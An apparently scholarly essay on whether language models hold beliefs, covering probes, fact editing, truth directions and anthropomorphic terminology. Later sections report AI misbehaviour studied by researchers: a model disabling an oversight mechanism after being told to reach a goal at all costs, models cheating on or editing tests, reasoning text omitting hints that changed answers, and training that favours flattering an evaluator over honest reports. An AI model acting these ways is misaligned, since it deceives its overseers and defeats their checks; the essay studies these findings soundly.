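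The philosopher Andy Clark looked instead at activations. One of his examples was NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. When researchers grouped its hidden-layer activations by similarity, vowels and consonants fell into separate groups. Networks trained from different random starting weights ended up with very different final weights but similar groups of activations.

Ramsey and his co-authors anticipated this reply. An activation lasts only while the network processes an input, but a person still believes that dogs have fur while she is asleep. They argued that the lasting belief can't be a disposition to produce the right activations either, because such a disposition is not a separate state that can cause anything. This objection seems hasty, since in the two-weight network the disposition to accept P depends on a quantity that we can identify and change.

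However, this is easy with only two weights. For a network with hidden layers, we can always define "the set of all weights that lead it to answer 'true' to P", but that only restates its behaviour. A useful description has to be simpler and predict something new, such as how changing one answer affects the others. Whether a particular network has such a description is an empirical question.

### Finding a fact and changing it

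Researchers have asked this question about language models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave a model prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They then added noise to the input for the name, so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". Next, they restored the original activations a few at a time to find which ones brought the answer back. This method, called causal tracing, pointed to the middle layers. They could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing the weights in one of those layers.

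*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the edit worked because tracing had shown where the fact was. It found that tracing results gave essentially no indication of which layer would be best to edit when replacing one fact with another. Editing layers other than those where tracing had located a fact could still change it. In one of several variants of the task, tracing results had some relation to editing success, but which layer was edited predicted success far better.

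A change can correct a decision without being made where the relevant information is stored. Suppose the lender's database wrongly records two late payments for an applicant. An engineer can correct the record, or can add a later rule that gives this applicant 12 extra points. Either change fixes the decision, but the rule's success doesn't show that the lender stored its payment records in that part of the system. Each layer of a language model likewise adds to the results of earlier layers, so a change in one place can override information that comes from another.

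Later work suggests that locating information can help researchers edit it after all, if they study how the model retrieves it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) targeted the components that look facts up, instead of those found by tracing the output. These edits held up better when the question format changed, and made it harder to retrain the model to give the old answers.

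There is also evidence against the reverse inference, from a successful edit to a location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes a case where the best possible edits at randomly chosen places worked as well as retraining the whole model. An edit can also change less than it seems to. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that edited models often don't change their answers about things that follow from the new fact. If a model says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but still recommends the Paris metro to get there, the edit has changed an answer without clearly changing a belief.

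### Justification and difficulty

These results make it hard to show that a particular part of a language model stores a particular fact, but they don't show that the model lacks the fact. If a bank encrypts its customer records, there may be no separate stretch of data that holds one customer's late payments, and changing the number of late payments may alter a whole block of data, but the bank still has a record of them. The bank has a key that recovers each record, whereas researchers have to discover how to read a network and may fail. Shared storage also doesn't separate learned components from engineered ones, since a fitted scorecard is learned but keeps one coefficient per input.

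For a claim about a whole system, then, shared storage affects only how hard it is to gather evidence. For a claim about a part, such as "this layer holds the model's belief about the Eiffel Tower", it also affects whether the claim is justified. That claim can be false even if the model as a whole treats the tower as being in Paris.

A component's history can directly affect whether we are justified in saying that it believes something or treats it as important. If Dretske or Millikan is right, a state's past helps make it a representation and determines when it is wrong, so present testing cannot replace evidence about where the state came from. On their accounts, the state's effects, or what it tracked, must explain why it is there. A hand-typed weight that survived years of use may meet this condition, but a network that got its weights by accident would not. Even if both accounts are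 wrong, evidence about a component's history is still a useful clue to how it will behave in unfamiliar cases.

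## What evidence shows that an internal state works as a belief?

A state can explain what a network does now only if the network uses it, however the state arose. To show that part of a language model holds a belief, researchers therefore have to find a candidate state and test its effects. Smolin and Wilder studied models' answers and didn't attempt this. Most searches for such a state begin with a *probe*, a small separate model trained to read a property from a network's activations.

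Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used a method from Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell to train probes on LLaMA 30B, Meta's 60-layer language model. They gave the model statements that people had labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false), and recorded its activations in a late layer. They used the activations at the last word because activations in this type of model can draw on earlier words but not later ones.

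The probe receives the activations but not the statement. If it is linear, it works like a regression:

probability of "true" = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations, and σ is the sigmoid function. Training adjusts the probe's weights to bring its outputs closer to the labels, while the language model's weights stay the same. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were small neural networks, trained in the same way. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training data. In the fourth-last layer, accuracy ranged from 73% on animals to 97% on capital cities, compared with about 50% for guessing.

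### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe with enough weights and training examples can learn almost anything from activations that preserve the words of the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. Their probes identified parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45. If "dog" drew label 17, it kept that label in every sentence. Grammar is no help in predicting such labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

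selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% of parts of speech right and 71.2% of the random labels, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did about as well on parts of speech (97.3%), but it also got 92.8% of the random labels right, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The larger probe's success is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorise so much might label parts of speech correctly even if ELMo encoded no grammar. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.

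The check also has problems. The control task always gives a word the same label, whereas in real language a word like *love* can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the task relatively trivial and unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. Activations that clearly identify each word make the labels easier to memorise, so low selectivity may be partly due to the language model.

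A control is more informative if it tests for a shortcut that the researchers have reason to suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls. For a probe trained on statements about cities, a similar control might give each city a random label, to measure how well the probe can do by memorising names.

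Another check is to train the same probe on a network of the same design with random weights. If the probe does equally well there, its success on the trained network is not evidence of anything that network learned. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues applied this comparison to sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many candidate features. They found that the features' scores on standard automatic interpretability measures were similar in trained and random networks. A random network's activations still carry information about the input words, which may be enough to produce features that people can label.

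### Information present and information used

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the insides of networks, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But the network may not use it. Suppose the lender's computer loads an applicant's whole file, including her phone number, before it applies the formula. A probe on the computer's memory could read the phone number perfectly, but changing the number would not alter her score.

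A probe can also use a network's information to produce accurate outputs that are not the network's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. When he expects a price to rise, she predicts that it will fall. Her forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on his, but they are the opposite of what he believes, and he buys shares based on his own forecasts. A probe is in the forecaster's position because it is trained to match the labels by whatever means work.

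To find out whether a network uses an internal state, researchers have to change the state and see whether and how the output changes. They also need to know what the state represents, since the effect could come from something that is only correlated with truth.

### The word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell's statements included very few negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann added "not" to some of them and tested the probes again. On scientific facts, accuracy fell from 81–83%, depending on the layer, to 37–41%. A probe that had found nothing relevant would have scored about 50%, so these probes were picking up something that went with truth in plain statements but tended to go with falsehood in negated ones. Adding 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

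*Truth is Universal* (2024) offers an explanation. It finds two directions in the activations (a direction is a weighted combination of them). The general direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The reversing direction also separates them, but it reverses for negated statements. The table shows a simplified version in which each direction's value is 1 or −1, and a probe adds the general value to twice the reversing value.

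| Statement | General value | Reversing value | Probe's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Paris is in Poland (false) | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Poland (true) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 1 | 1 |

If the probe outputs "true" for totals above zero, it gets both plain statements right and both negated ones wrong. Training only on plain statements would not reveal the mistake, because the two values always agree on them. If the training set also includes negated statements, only the general value works for every statement.

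A failed probe doesn't prove that the language model lacks a general state for truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. A probe passes the paper's test if it ranks true negated statements above false ones more often than chance, which is a low standard for reading beliefs from a model.

Labels aren't the only way to train a probe. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed using pairs of opposite statements, without telling the probe which is true. If p is the probe's output for a statement and q its output for the negation, training minimises

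(1 − p − q)² + (smaller of p and q)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of opposites should. The other term keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. But a probe can also bring the total to zero by outputting 1 for every statement without "not" and 0 for every statement with it. Levinstein and Herrmann found roughly this behavior in two of the three layers they report for LLaMA 30B. In one of them, the average output was 0.990 for plain statements and 0.012 for negated ones. Accuracy across their training runs was between 50% and 57%, and 50% is the minimum possible with this method. Burns and colleagues had got much better results on other models, often above 80%, so the failure isn't universal, but it shows that a probe can satisfy a rule of probability without distinguishing true statements from false ones.

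### Changing the state

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, combined better-controlled probes with interventions. They tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 model on simple statements, and the opposites of those statements, about cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words. In the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. A probe that only detected city names or familiar word pairs could not have done this.

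The truth probes were detecting more than how probable the text was. LLaMA-2-70B tends to assign higher probability to true translations than to false ones, with a correlation of 0.95 between truth and probability. For negated translations the correlation is −0.89, because the model still tends to assign the highest probability to the word's correct meaning after "does not mean", which makes the statement false. Probes trained only to distinguish likely from unlikely text did well on ordinary translations but worse than chance on some sets where the likelier statements were often false.

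For the interventions, Marks and Tegmark gave the model two translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and a third to label. They then moved its activations along a probe's direction, to push a false statement towards "true" or a true one towards "false". Let the score be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". The effect of pushing false statements towards "true" is:

effect = (score after the push − normal score for false statements) ÷ (normal score for true statements − normal score for false statements)

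If false statements normally score −0.6, true ones score 0.8, and a push raises the false ones to 0.5, the effect is 1.1 ÷ 1.4 = 0.79. An effect of 0 means the push did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones. The table gives some of the results. "Difference of means" is the direction from the average activations for false statements to the average for true ones (or, in the last row, from unlikely to likely text).

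| Text used to find the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
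| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

These are strong effects, especially since the directions in the top four rows came from statements about cities and the tests used Spanish words. The results also show that how accurately a direction classifies statements is a poor guide to how much the model uses it. The two methods classified the translations about equally well, but in the 13B model, the direction that logistic regression found in statements about cities had an effect of only 0.13, compared with 0.77 for the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark explain that logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from other features. Haufe and colleagues drew the same distinction for brain recordings, where the best filter for extracting a signal differs from the pattern that shows where the signal is.

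In the last row, a direction that separates likely from unlikely text had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13B model, even though it is a poor guide to truth in general. An intervention's effect may therefore not show that a direction represents truth. Truth and probability are so closely correlated in the translations that pushing the model towards "probable" may look much like pushing it towards "true". Repeating the experiment on negated translations, where truth and probability diverge, would be a stricter test. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their statements are all uncontroversial, so their truth direction might represent "commonly believed" rather than "true".

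### What else might a truth probe detect?

Later studies help explain both why truth directions exist and why probes are unreliable. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer language model on text where true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. More slowly, it also learned to separate true from false statements along a direction, which improved its predictions of the text that followed. Experiments on larger, ordinary language models fitted this account.

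This makes tracking truth useful for a language model even if it is trained only to predict text. It also means that after the model reads a false statement, its internal state might represent the writer as unreliable rather than the statement as false. These two interpretations lead to different predictions about a true statement in the middle of a conspiracy theorist's speech.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined cases like this. They had language models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality and tested whether eight existing probes still flagged the falsehoods. Many did not, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers both came after the same instructions to play the character. The researchers then built three sets of examples in which truth was negatively correlated with something that might be confused with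 it. Many of the probes strongly tracked whether the model was following its instructions, or how likely the response was, because these had gone with truth in the probes' training data.

A probe that follows the character could still be detecting something that the model uses, since playing a conspiracy theorist well requires keeping track of what he thinks. In that case, it is more accurate to say that the model represents the character's belief that the moon landing was faked than to say that the model believes it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies three flawed assumptions behind existing methods and proposes a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes. A probe with only two classes has to label every statement true or false, even one about which the model has no information.

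### Four criteria, and a failure of each

After their experiments, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a state is more belief-like the better it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each criterion is a matter of degree, and the experiments above include a failure to meet each one.

*Accuracy* requires the state, as decoded by a probe, to be mostly right about matters the language model should have true beliefs about. The paper requires this because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. The states that the unsupervised probes found in LLaMA 30B fail this test, with accuracy close to 50%. Researchers can apply the test only where they know the answers, so they can't use it on whether people have free will or on a forecast for 2050.

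*Coherence* requires the state to be consistent across related statements. If a probe assigns 0.9 to "The earth orbits the sun", it should assign about 0.1 to the negation. It should also assign similar values to "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", and be able to handle two statements joined by "and". The probes trained on plain statements failed this test because they often classified a statement and its negation the same way. The unsupervised probes nearly satisfied the negation rule but were very inaccurate, so neither accuracy nor coherence can replace the other.

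*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work for different subjects. In the smaller of Marks and Tegmark's two larger models, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated into true and false along opposite directions. A probe trained on one set would have to be reversed for the other, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as a different method. In the 70B model, the two sets shared a direction. Uniformity is the most debatable criterion because it is partly about our convenience. A language model might track truth differently for each subject, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it would then have beliefs in some sense, though not a single belief-like state. Better tools could also reveal a common method where we now see several.

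*Use* requires the language model to rely on the state as a belief. The logistic-regression direction, with an effect of 0.13, does badly on this criterion even though its probe was accurate. The effect on the output also has to be appropriate. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it recommends the newspaper, that is good evidence of use. If it starts writing nonsense, they may only have damaged it. Appropriateness is hard to test in general, because a model that aims to deceive would also benefit from true beliefs but would produce quite different text.

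By these standards, the difference-of-means direction in LLaMA-2-70B is a fairly good candidate for a belief-like state about simple facts. It is accurate and carries over between several subjects, and moving activations along it changes how the model labels statements. But labelling statements as true or false is a narrow use. If the intervention left the model's advice, plans and arguments unchanged, "the part that controls true-or-false labels" would describe the direction better than "belief".

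### Does the state answer to norms?

On some views, a state could meet all four criteria and still not be a belief. *Are language models rational?* argues that a belief must be subject to norms that require it to be true and consistent with the system's other beliefs. A toaster with an odd setting isn't irrational, because norms of rationality don't apply to it. The four criteria measure how accurate and coherent a state is, but they don't establish whether such norms apply to it.

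The paper applies this to models trained only to predict text. Suppose most of the training texts repeat a popular myth. A state that represents the myth as true helps the model predict how such texts continue, so it performs its function. If half the texts assert something and the other half deny it, a model that gives weight to both has learned its data well. On this argument, even a detailed representation of the world doesn't consist of beliefs if its only function is to predict text.

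Herrmann and Levinstein's partial answer is that a system can track truth as a means to some other goal, as humans do even though natural selection favoured reproduction. This is a good reply to the claim that a text predictor can't track truth, and Ravfogel's small model shows one way a predictor might do so. But their answer doesn't show that a false state would be defective if it predicted text just as well as a true one.

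The norms might still apply after further training. If developers reward truthful answers, representing what is true may become part of the function of the states that produce those answers. *Are language models rational?* concludes that models trained in this way might well have beliefs and that norms of coherence might well apply to them. One difficulty it mentions is that human raters can reward only what they take to be true.

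To apply norms to degrees of belief, the paper needs a measure of how strongly a model believes something. It asks the model whether p is the case and compares the probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing. In the simplest version:

strength of belief in p = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model has a 0.6 chance of answering "yes" when asked whether p is true, a 0.2 chance of answering "no" and a 0.2 chance of avoiding the question, its strength for "p" is 0.75, the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of either answer. If its strength for "not p" is 0.5, the two add up to 1.25, which breaks the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1.

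The philosopher James Joyce proved that whenever strengths of belief break the rules of probability, some alternative that follows the rules is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. Breaking them would therefore be a fault in anything that aims at truth. We can score each strength by its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. Strengths of 0.75 for p and 0.5 for not-p score 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 if p is true and 0.5625 + 0.25 = 0.8125 if p is false. Strengths of 0.625 and 0.375, which add up to 1, score lower in both cases, at 0.28125 and 0.78125.

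This argument for coherence applies only to something that already aims at accuracy, so it can't show that a language model has that aim. If we don't know whether it does, we can't easily tell whether its incoherent answers are a failure of rationality or a successful imitation of incoherent texts. Experiments on activations won't resolve this, because the dispute is about what the states are for. Evidence about training is more relevant, though people who think a state's function doesn't depend on its history will probably find the four criteria sufficient.

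### What rewarding honest answers can't guarantee

Researchers would need probes less if developers could train a model to report its beliefs honestly. The computer scientist Paul Christiano and two colleagues named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021. It is hardest when a model has information that its developers lack, because they can't check its answers directly. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee honest reporting.

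One definition of an honest answer is the answer that the system itself considers most probable, which may not be the true one. For example, if a football referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, he is honest even when he repeats one of their mistakes.

Suppose developers train a system to judge whether pieces of computer code are correct, and an engineer checks its answers. The system could learn to report its own view of the code, or it could learn to predict what the engineer will conclude. If the engineer judges all 1,000 training examples correctly, both strategies can score perfectly. Their answers differ when the code has a flaw too subtle for her to notice. The honest system reports the flaw, while the system that predicts her conclusion, which Friedl and colleagues call an *evaluation simulator*, answers that the code is fine.

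Their main theorem says that a training method may produce the simulator if three conditions hold:

- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere.
- The reward depends on the evaluator's best guess.
- The method has no preference among systems that perform optimally in training.

A companion theorem covers an evaluator who does make mistakes in training. If the system can learn to predict those mistakes, every fully capable system will be a simulator, because repeating the mistakes earns more reward than correcting them.

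The title is stronger than the main theorem, which shows that honesty isn't guaranteed but could still result. Much depends on the third condition. A real training process might favour honest systems, perhaps because their strategy is easier to learn, or it might favour simulators. The theorem doesn't establish which is more likely. It also concerns methods that assess a system only by its behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers might include evidence from inside the system in their feedback.

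Other assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice. The proof represents a system's beliefs as a model of what causes what, with the same variables as the real environment, and assumes that every question refers clearly to one of those variables. A real system might divide the world up so differently that a question corresponds to nothing in its model, leaving it unclear what an honest answer would be. The proof also assumes that the system is never wrong about what it observes directly. Finally, it assumes that the system has beliefs, so it provides no evidence that any actual system has them.

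Probes don't avoid the difficulty entirely. Levinstein and Herrmann note that a probe learns to predict the labels in its training set, which are written by people. "True" and "what the labellers think is true" give the same label for every statement the labellers get right. Friedl and colleagues' theorem is about training whole systems, so it doesn't apply directly to probes, but researchers using probes have the same trouble telling the two apart. Unlike a developer who sees only answers, they can intervene on the state and look for further differences.

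### Emotion concepts and a global workspace

Researchers also use mental words for states that have little to do with true and false statements, as in the 2026 study *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*. Having the concept of an emotion is different from feeling it. A novelist needs the concept of despair to write a desperate character, but doesn't need to feel despair while writing.

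Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that separates stories about desperate people from other stories. When they add it to the activations during a programming task, the model cheats on the tests more often. The experiment shows that adding the direction caused more cheating. The label "desperation" comes from the stories used to find the direction, and it adds nothing to that measurement. It is useful if it helps researchers predict something new, such as more reckless gambling in a game.

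The four criteria help specify what the label might mean. Researchers can test accuracy if the state stands for "this character is desperate", because readers can judge the character independently, but if it stands for the model's own desperation, there is no agreed fact to compare it with. A coherent state should respond differently to "she was desperate" and "she was not desperate at all", whereas a detector of the word would not. Uniformity requires the same direction to work in stories, conversations and programming. The cheating experiment provides evidence about use. A state that meets all four criteria would at most be a belief that someone is desperate, which leaves open whether the model feels anything.

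The other study is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness associated with the psychologist Bernard Baars, in which information becomes conscious when it is available to many mental processes at once. A representation is "verbalizable" if the model can put its content into words.

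An intervention could test the part of this claim about what the states do. For example, researchers might replace a state for "Paris" with one for "Rome" while a model is planning a trip. If the model's answers about the language, the airport and the metro all change to suit Rome, many later computations probably rely on that state. This would be much better evidence of use than a change in one true-or-false label, and it would address the problem of edited models that say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but still recommend the Paris metro.

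An experiment that measures how widely a model uses a piece of information would not show whether the internal state carrying it is a belief. A person can describe an imagined trip to Rome and use it to answer many questions without believing that she is going. To distinguish belief from imagination, researchers would also need to test accuracy and coherence, for instance by checking whether the state changes when the model reads that the trip has been cancelled. The comparison with consciousness needs still more support, because supporters and critics of Baars's theory disagree about whether wide use of information is enough for consciousness.

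## What do readers infer from mental words and visible coefficients?

A researcher who names a direction in a network's activations "desperation" tells readers how to think about it before they see any results. Drew McDermott criticized an earlier form of this habit in 1976, when AI researchers were giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". Paine (2009), in a column with the same title as McDermott's paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains that these names describe what programmers would like a program to do rather than what it does.

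McDermott also proposed a test, which the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces. He suggests that a researcher who has called his program's main loop UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether he can convince himself or anyone else that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. Until he can, the name UNDERSTAND assumes what he has yet to show, and it may mislead him more than anyone else.

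Suppose the lender's programmer puts the scoring formula in a routine called JUDGE_CHARACTER. If we rename it G0034, it still adds up the same points, but nothing in it suggests a judgement of character. A routine called SORT would pass this renaming test, because anyone could still see that it puts lists in order. The test can't show that a name is wrong, since it removes good names along with bad ones. If "late payments" became x7, readers would no longer know that the number came from repayment records. But the test does make people look for evidence of a capacity beyond the name.

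The computer scientist Phil Agre thought the habit was more than careless naming. *wishful mnemonics* quotes his 1997 view that the practical purpose of AI was to build systems "whose operation can be narrated using intentional vocabulary". Researchers would give a word like "planning" a precise formal definition, build a program that met it, and then describe the program with the everyday word. Agre didn't accuse them of conscious deception, but he thought the vagueness of the words made their methods seem more widely applicable than they were.

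### Counting anthropomorphic sentences

To find out how common human-like descriptions have become, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed the abstracts of research papers. They adapted AnthroScore, a measure that hides the words for a system in a sentence and has a language model, RoBERTa, estimate which pronoun fits the gap:

score = ln(P("he" or "she") ÷ P("it"))

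For example, RoBERTa might give "he" or "she" a combined probability of 0.03 in "___ struggles to remember the instructions", and "it" a probability of 0.01, for a score of ln(3), or about 1.1. For "___ has twelve layers", the probabilities might be 0.001 and 0.2, for a score of about −5.3. Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if any of its sentences scored above zero.

| Abstracts | Period | Anthropomorphic at start | At end |
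|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | January 2023 to December 2024 | 34% | 40% |
| Computer science, on language models | January 2023 to December 2024 | over 40% | 48% |
| Language processing (ACL Anthology) | 2007 to 2022 | 5% | 11% |

The computer science figures come from 158,847 abstracts that mention a system, network or model, and the ACL figures from 41,836. The two collections contain different kinds of paper, so the gap between 11% in 2022 and 34% in January 2023 doesn't show a sudden change in how researchers write. In their introduction, Ibrahim and Cheng give the increase since 2007 as about 150%, but going from 5% to 11% is an increase of 120%. Rounding could account for the difference.

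The rise within each collection is probably real, but it isn't a rise in false statements. AnthroScore detects sentences that resemble sentences about people, and when Ibrahim and Cheng looked at the verbs in high-scoring sentences, they found many that researchers commonly use for language models. It is accurate to say that a model answers questions, even if "she" would fit the sentence. An abstract with more sentences also has more chances to include one that scores above zero.

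Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned about the assumptions behind the words. They examine five, each with an alternative that they think researchers have neglected:

- *Human-like methods are best for training.* Models usually process text in word-like pieces, which makes them sensitive to spelling errors. Methods that work on raw bytes may avoid this.
- *A safe model must reason about human values.* Engineers could instead try to keep its outputs within specified limits, as they do with other control systems.
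- *Tests for people are good tests for models.* Such tests can miss failures peculiar to language models, which are sensitive to how common a task or wording was in their training data.
- *Human-like behaviour calls for human-like judgements.* Calling an output deceptive suggests an intention to deceive, when the model may be playing a role that its instructions set up.
- *Using a model is like talking to a person.* A structured form may get better results than a conversation.

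These are claims about missed opportunities, which are hard to prove. Ibrahim and Cheng acknowledge that the same assumptions also led to successes, including asking a model to work step by step. They want researchers to use both kinds of thinking and don't propose eliminating anthropomorphism.

### Is the text before an answer reasoning?

Many recent language models write a long passage before answering, and developers call this passage a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or thinking. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that such names are dangerous because the passage may have no logical connection with the answer. They prefer "intermediate tokens", where tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes.

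The argument starts from training. A typical procedure gives a model a problem, lets it write intermediate text and an answer, and rewards it if the answer is right. The reward usually doesn't depend on whether the intermediate text makes sense, so training can improve the answers without making the text a valid argument for them.

This is hard to check in a large commercial model, whose intermediate text can run to pages even for a simple problem. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore describe experiments with transformers that learned to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored it, and the path that A* found. Because A* follows exact rules, the researchers could check whether a trained model's records were valid. They found that valid records correlated only loosely with correct paths, especially in mazes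 unlike those used in training.

They then trained other models on records swapped between mazes, so that each record described exploring the wrong maze. These models found paths as well as the originals or better. Accuracy dipped only when the training examples mixed correct records with swapped ones. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that intermediate text may help because it gives the model a consistent pattern to fit, whatever the text means. In another study from the group, models trained on incorrect intermediate steps with correct answers did better at question answering than models trained on correct steps.

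These results are good evidence that intermediate text can improve a model's answers even when it doesn't correctly describe how to reach them. They are weaker evidence that models never use such text as reasoning, because a model trained on swapped records has to find the path some other way, while a model trained on correct records might still rely on them. Researchers could test this by altering a correct record halfway through and checking whether the path changes to match.

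Kambhampati and colleagues also criticise the developers of DeepSeek R1, who reported an "aha moment" when their model wrote that word in the middle of a solution. A person who says "aha" may be reporting a sudden realisation. The critics reply that the model has no such internal state, and that its next step differs from the last only because the text now includes one more word. The claim about internal states seems premature, because a model's activations change as it processes text, and researchers could test whether they change sharply near an "aha". But the critics are right that the word alone doesn't show that the model had such a state.

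Intermediate text can also leave out something that affected the answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes a study in which researchers slipped hints about the right answer into multiple-choice questions. The hints often caused models to switch answers, but the intermediate text mentioned relying on them in only 20–30% of cases. This result falls well short of showing that the models were trying to deceive, although some people have interpreted such omissions that way. People also leave things out when they explain a decision, often without knowing it.

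The dispute matters in practice because some safety researchers want to monitor models by reading their intermediate text. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) calls it unwise to rely on this in safety-critical work until there is evidence that the text corresponds to the model's internal computations. This caution is reasonable for anyone who would treat innocent text as proof of innocent behaviour, but a monitor that catches only some problems can still be useful. If a coding system writes that it will edit the tests instead of fixing the program, an engineer has a reason to check the tests, whether or not the sentence accurately describes the model's internal computations.

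### Chimpanzees and scheming

*Lessons from a Chimp* is about the claim that AI systems scheme, meaning they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. Summerfield and his co-authors, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, compare the research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. She could have been inventing a compound noun, or she could have been signing "water" and "bird" separately because she saw both.

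The psychologist Herb Terrace was at first enthusiastic about ape signing. But when he recorded all the sessions with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and analysed them statistically, he found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeated a request for an orange, with no evidence of grammar. According to Summerfield and colleagues, earlier researchers had relied on anecdotes and hadn't asked whether a more mundane process could produce the same signs.

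They advise researchers who study scheming to rely less on anecdotes, use proper control conditions, state their theories clearly and avoid "unwarranted mentalistic language". This advice still allows mental terms that the evidence supports. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told a model to achieve a goal at all costs, then let it discover that its developers had a different goal. In some runs, the model disabled an oversight mechanism. A report that "the model schemed" leaves out the instruction, so readers may assume that the model came up with the priority by itself.

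The plainer description is not necessarily more reassuring. A system that disables oversight because somebody told it to achieve a goal at all costs is dangerous, whether or not it schemes. But the two descriptions suggest different precautions. A control condition without the instruction would show whether the instruction caused the behaviour. If it did, developers should find out which instructions have this effect. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the risks seriously.

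### What readers do with coefficients and explanations

Visible coefficients can mislead readers, as mental words can. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people did not use a model more sensibly when they could see its coefficients. In a series of preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model used two inputs or eight and whether they showed participants its coefficients. The models' predictions were equivalent, so any difference in people's estimates had to come from what they saw.

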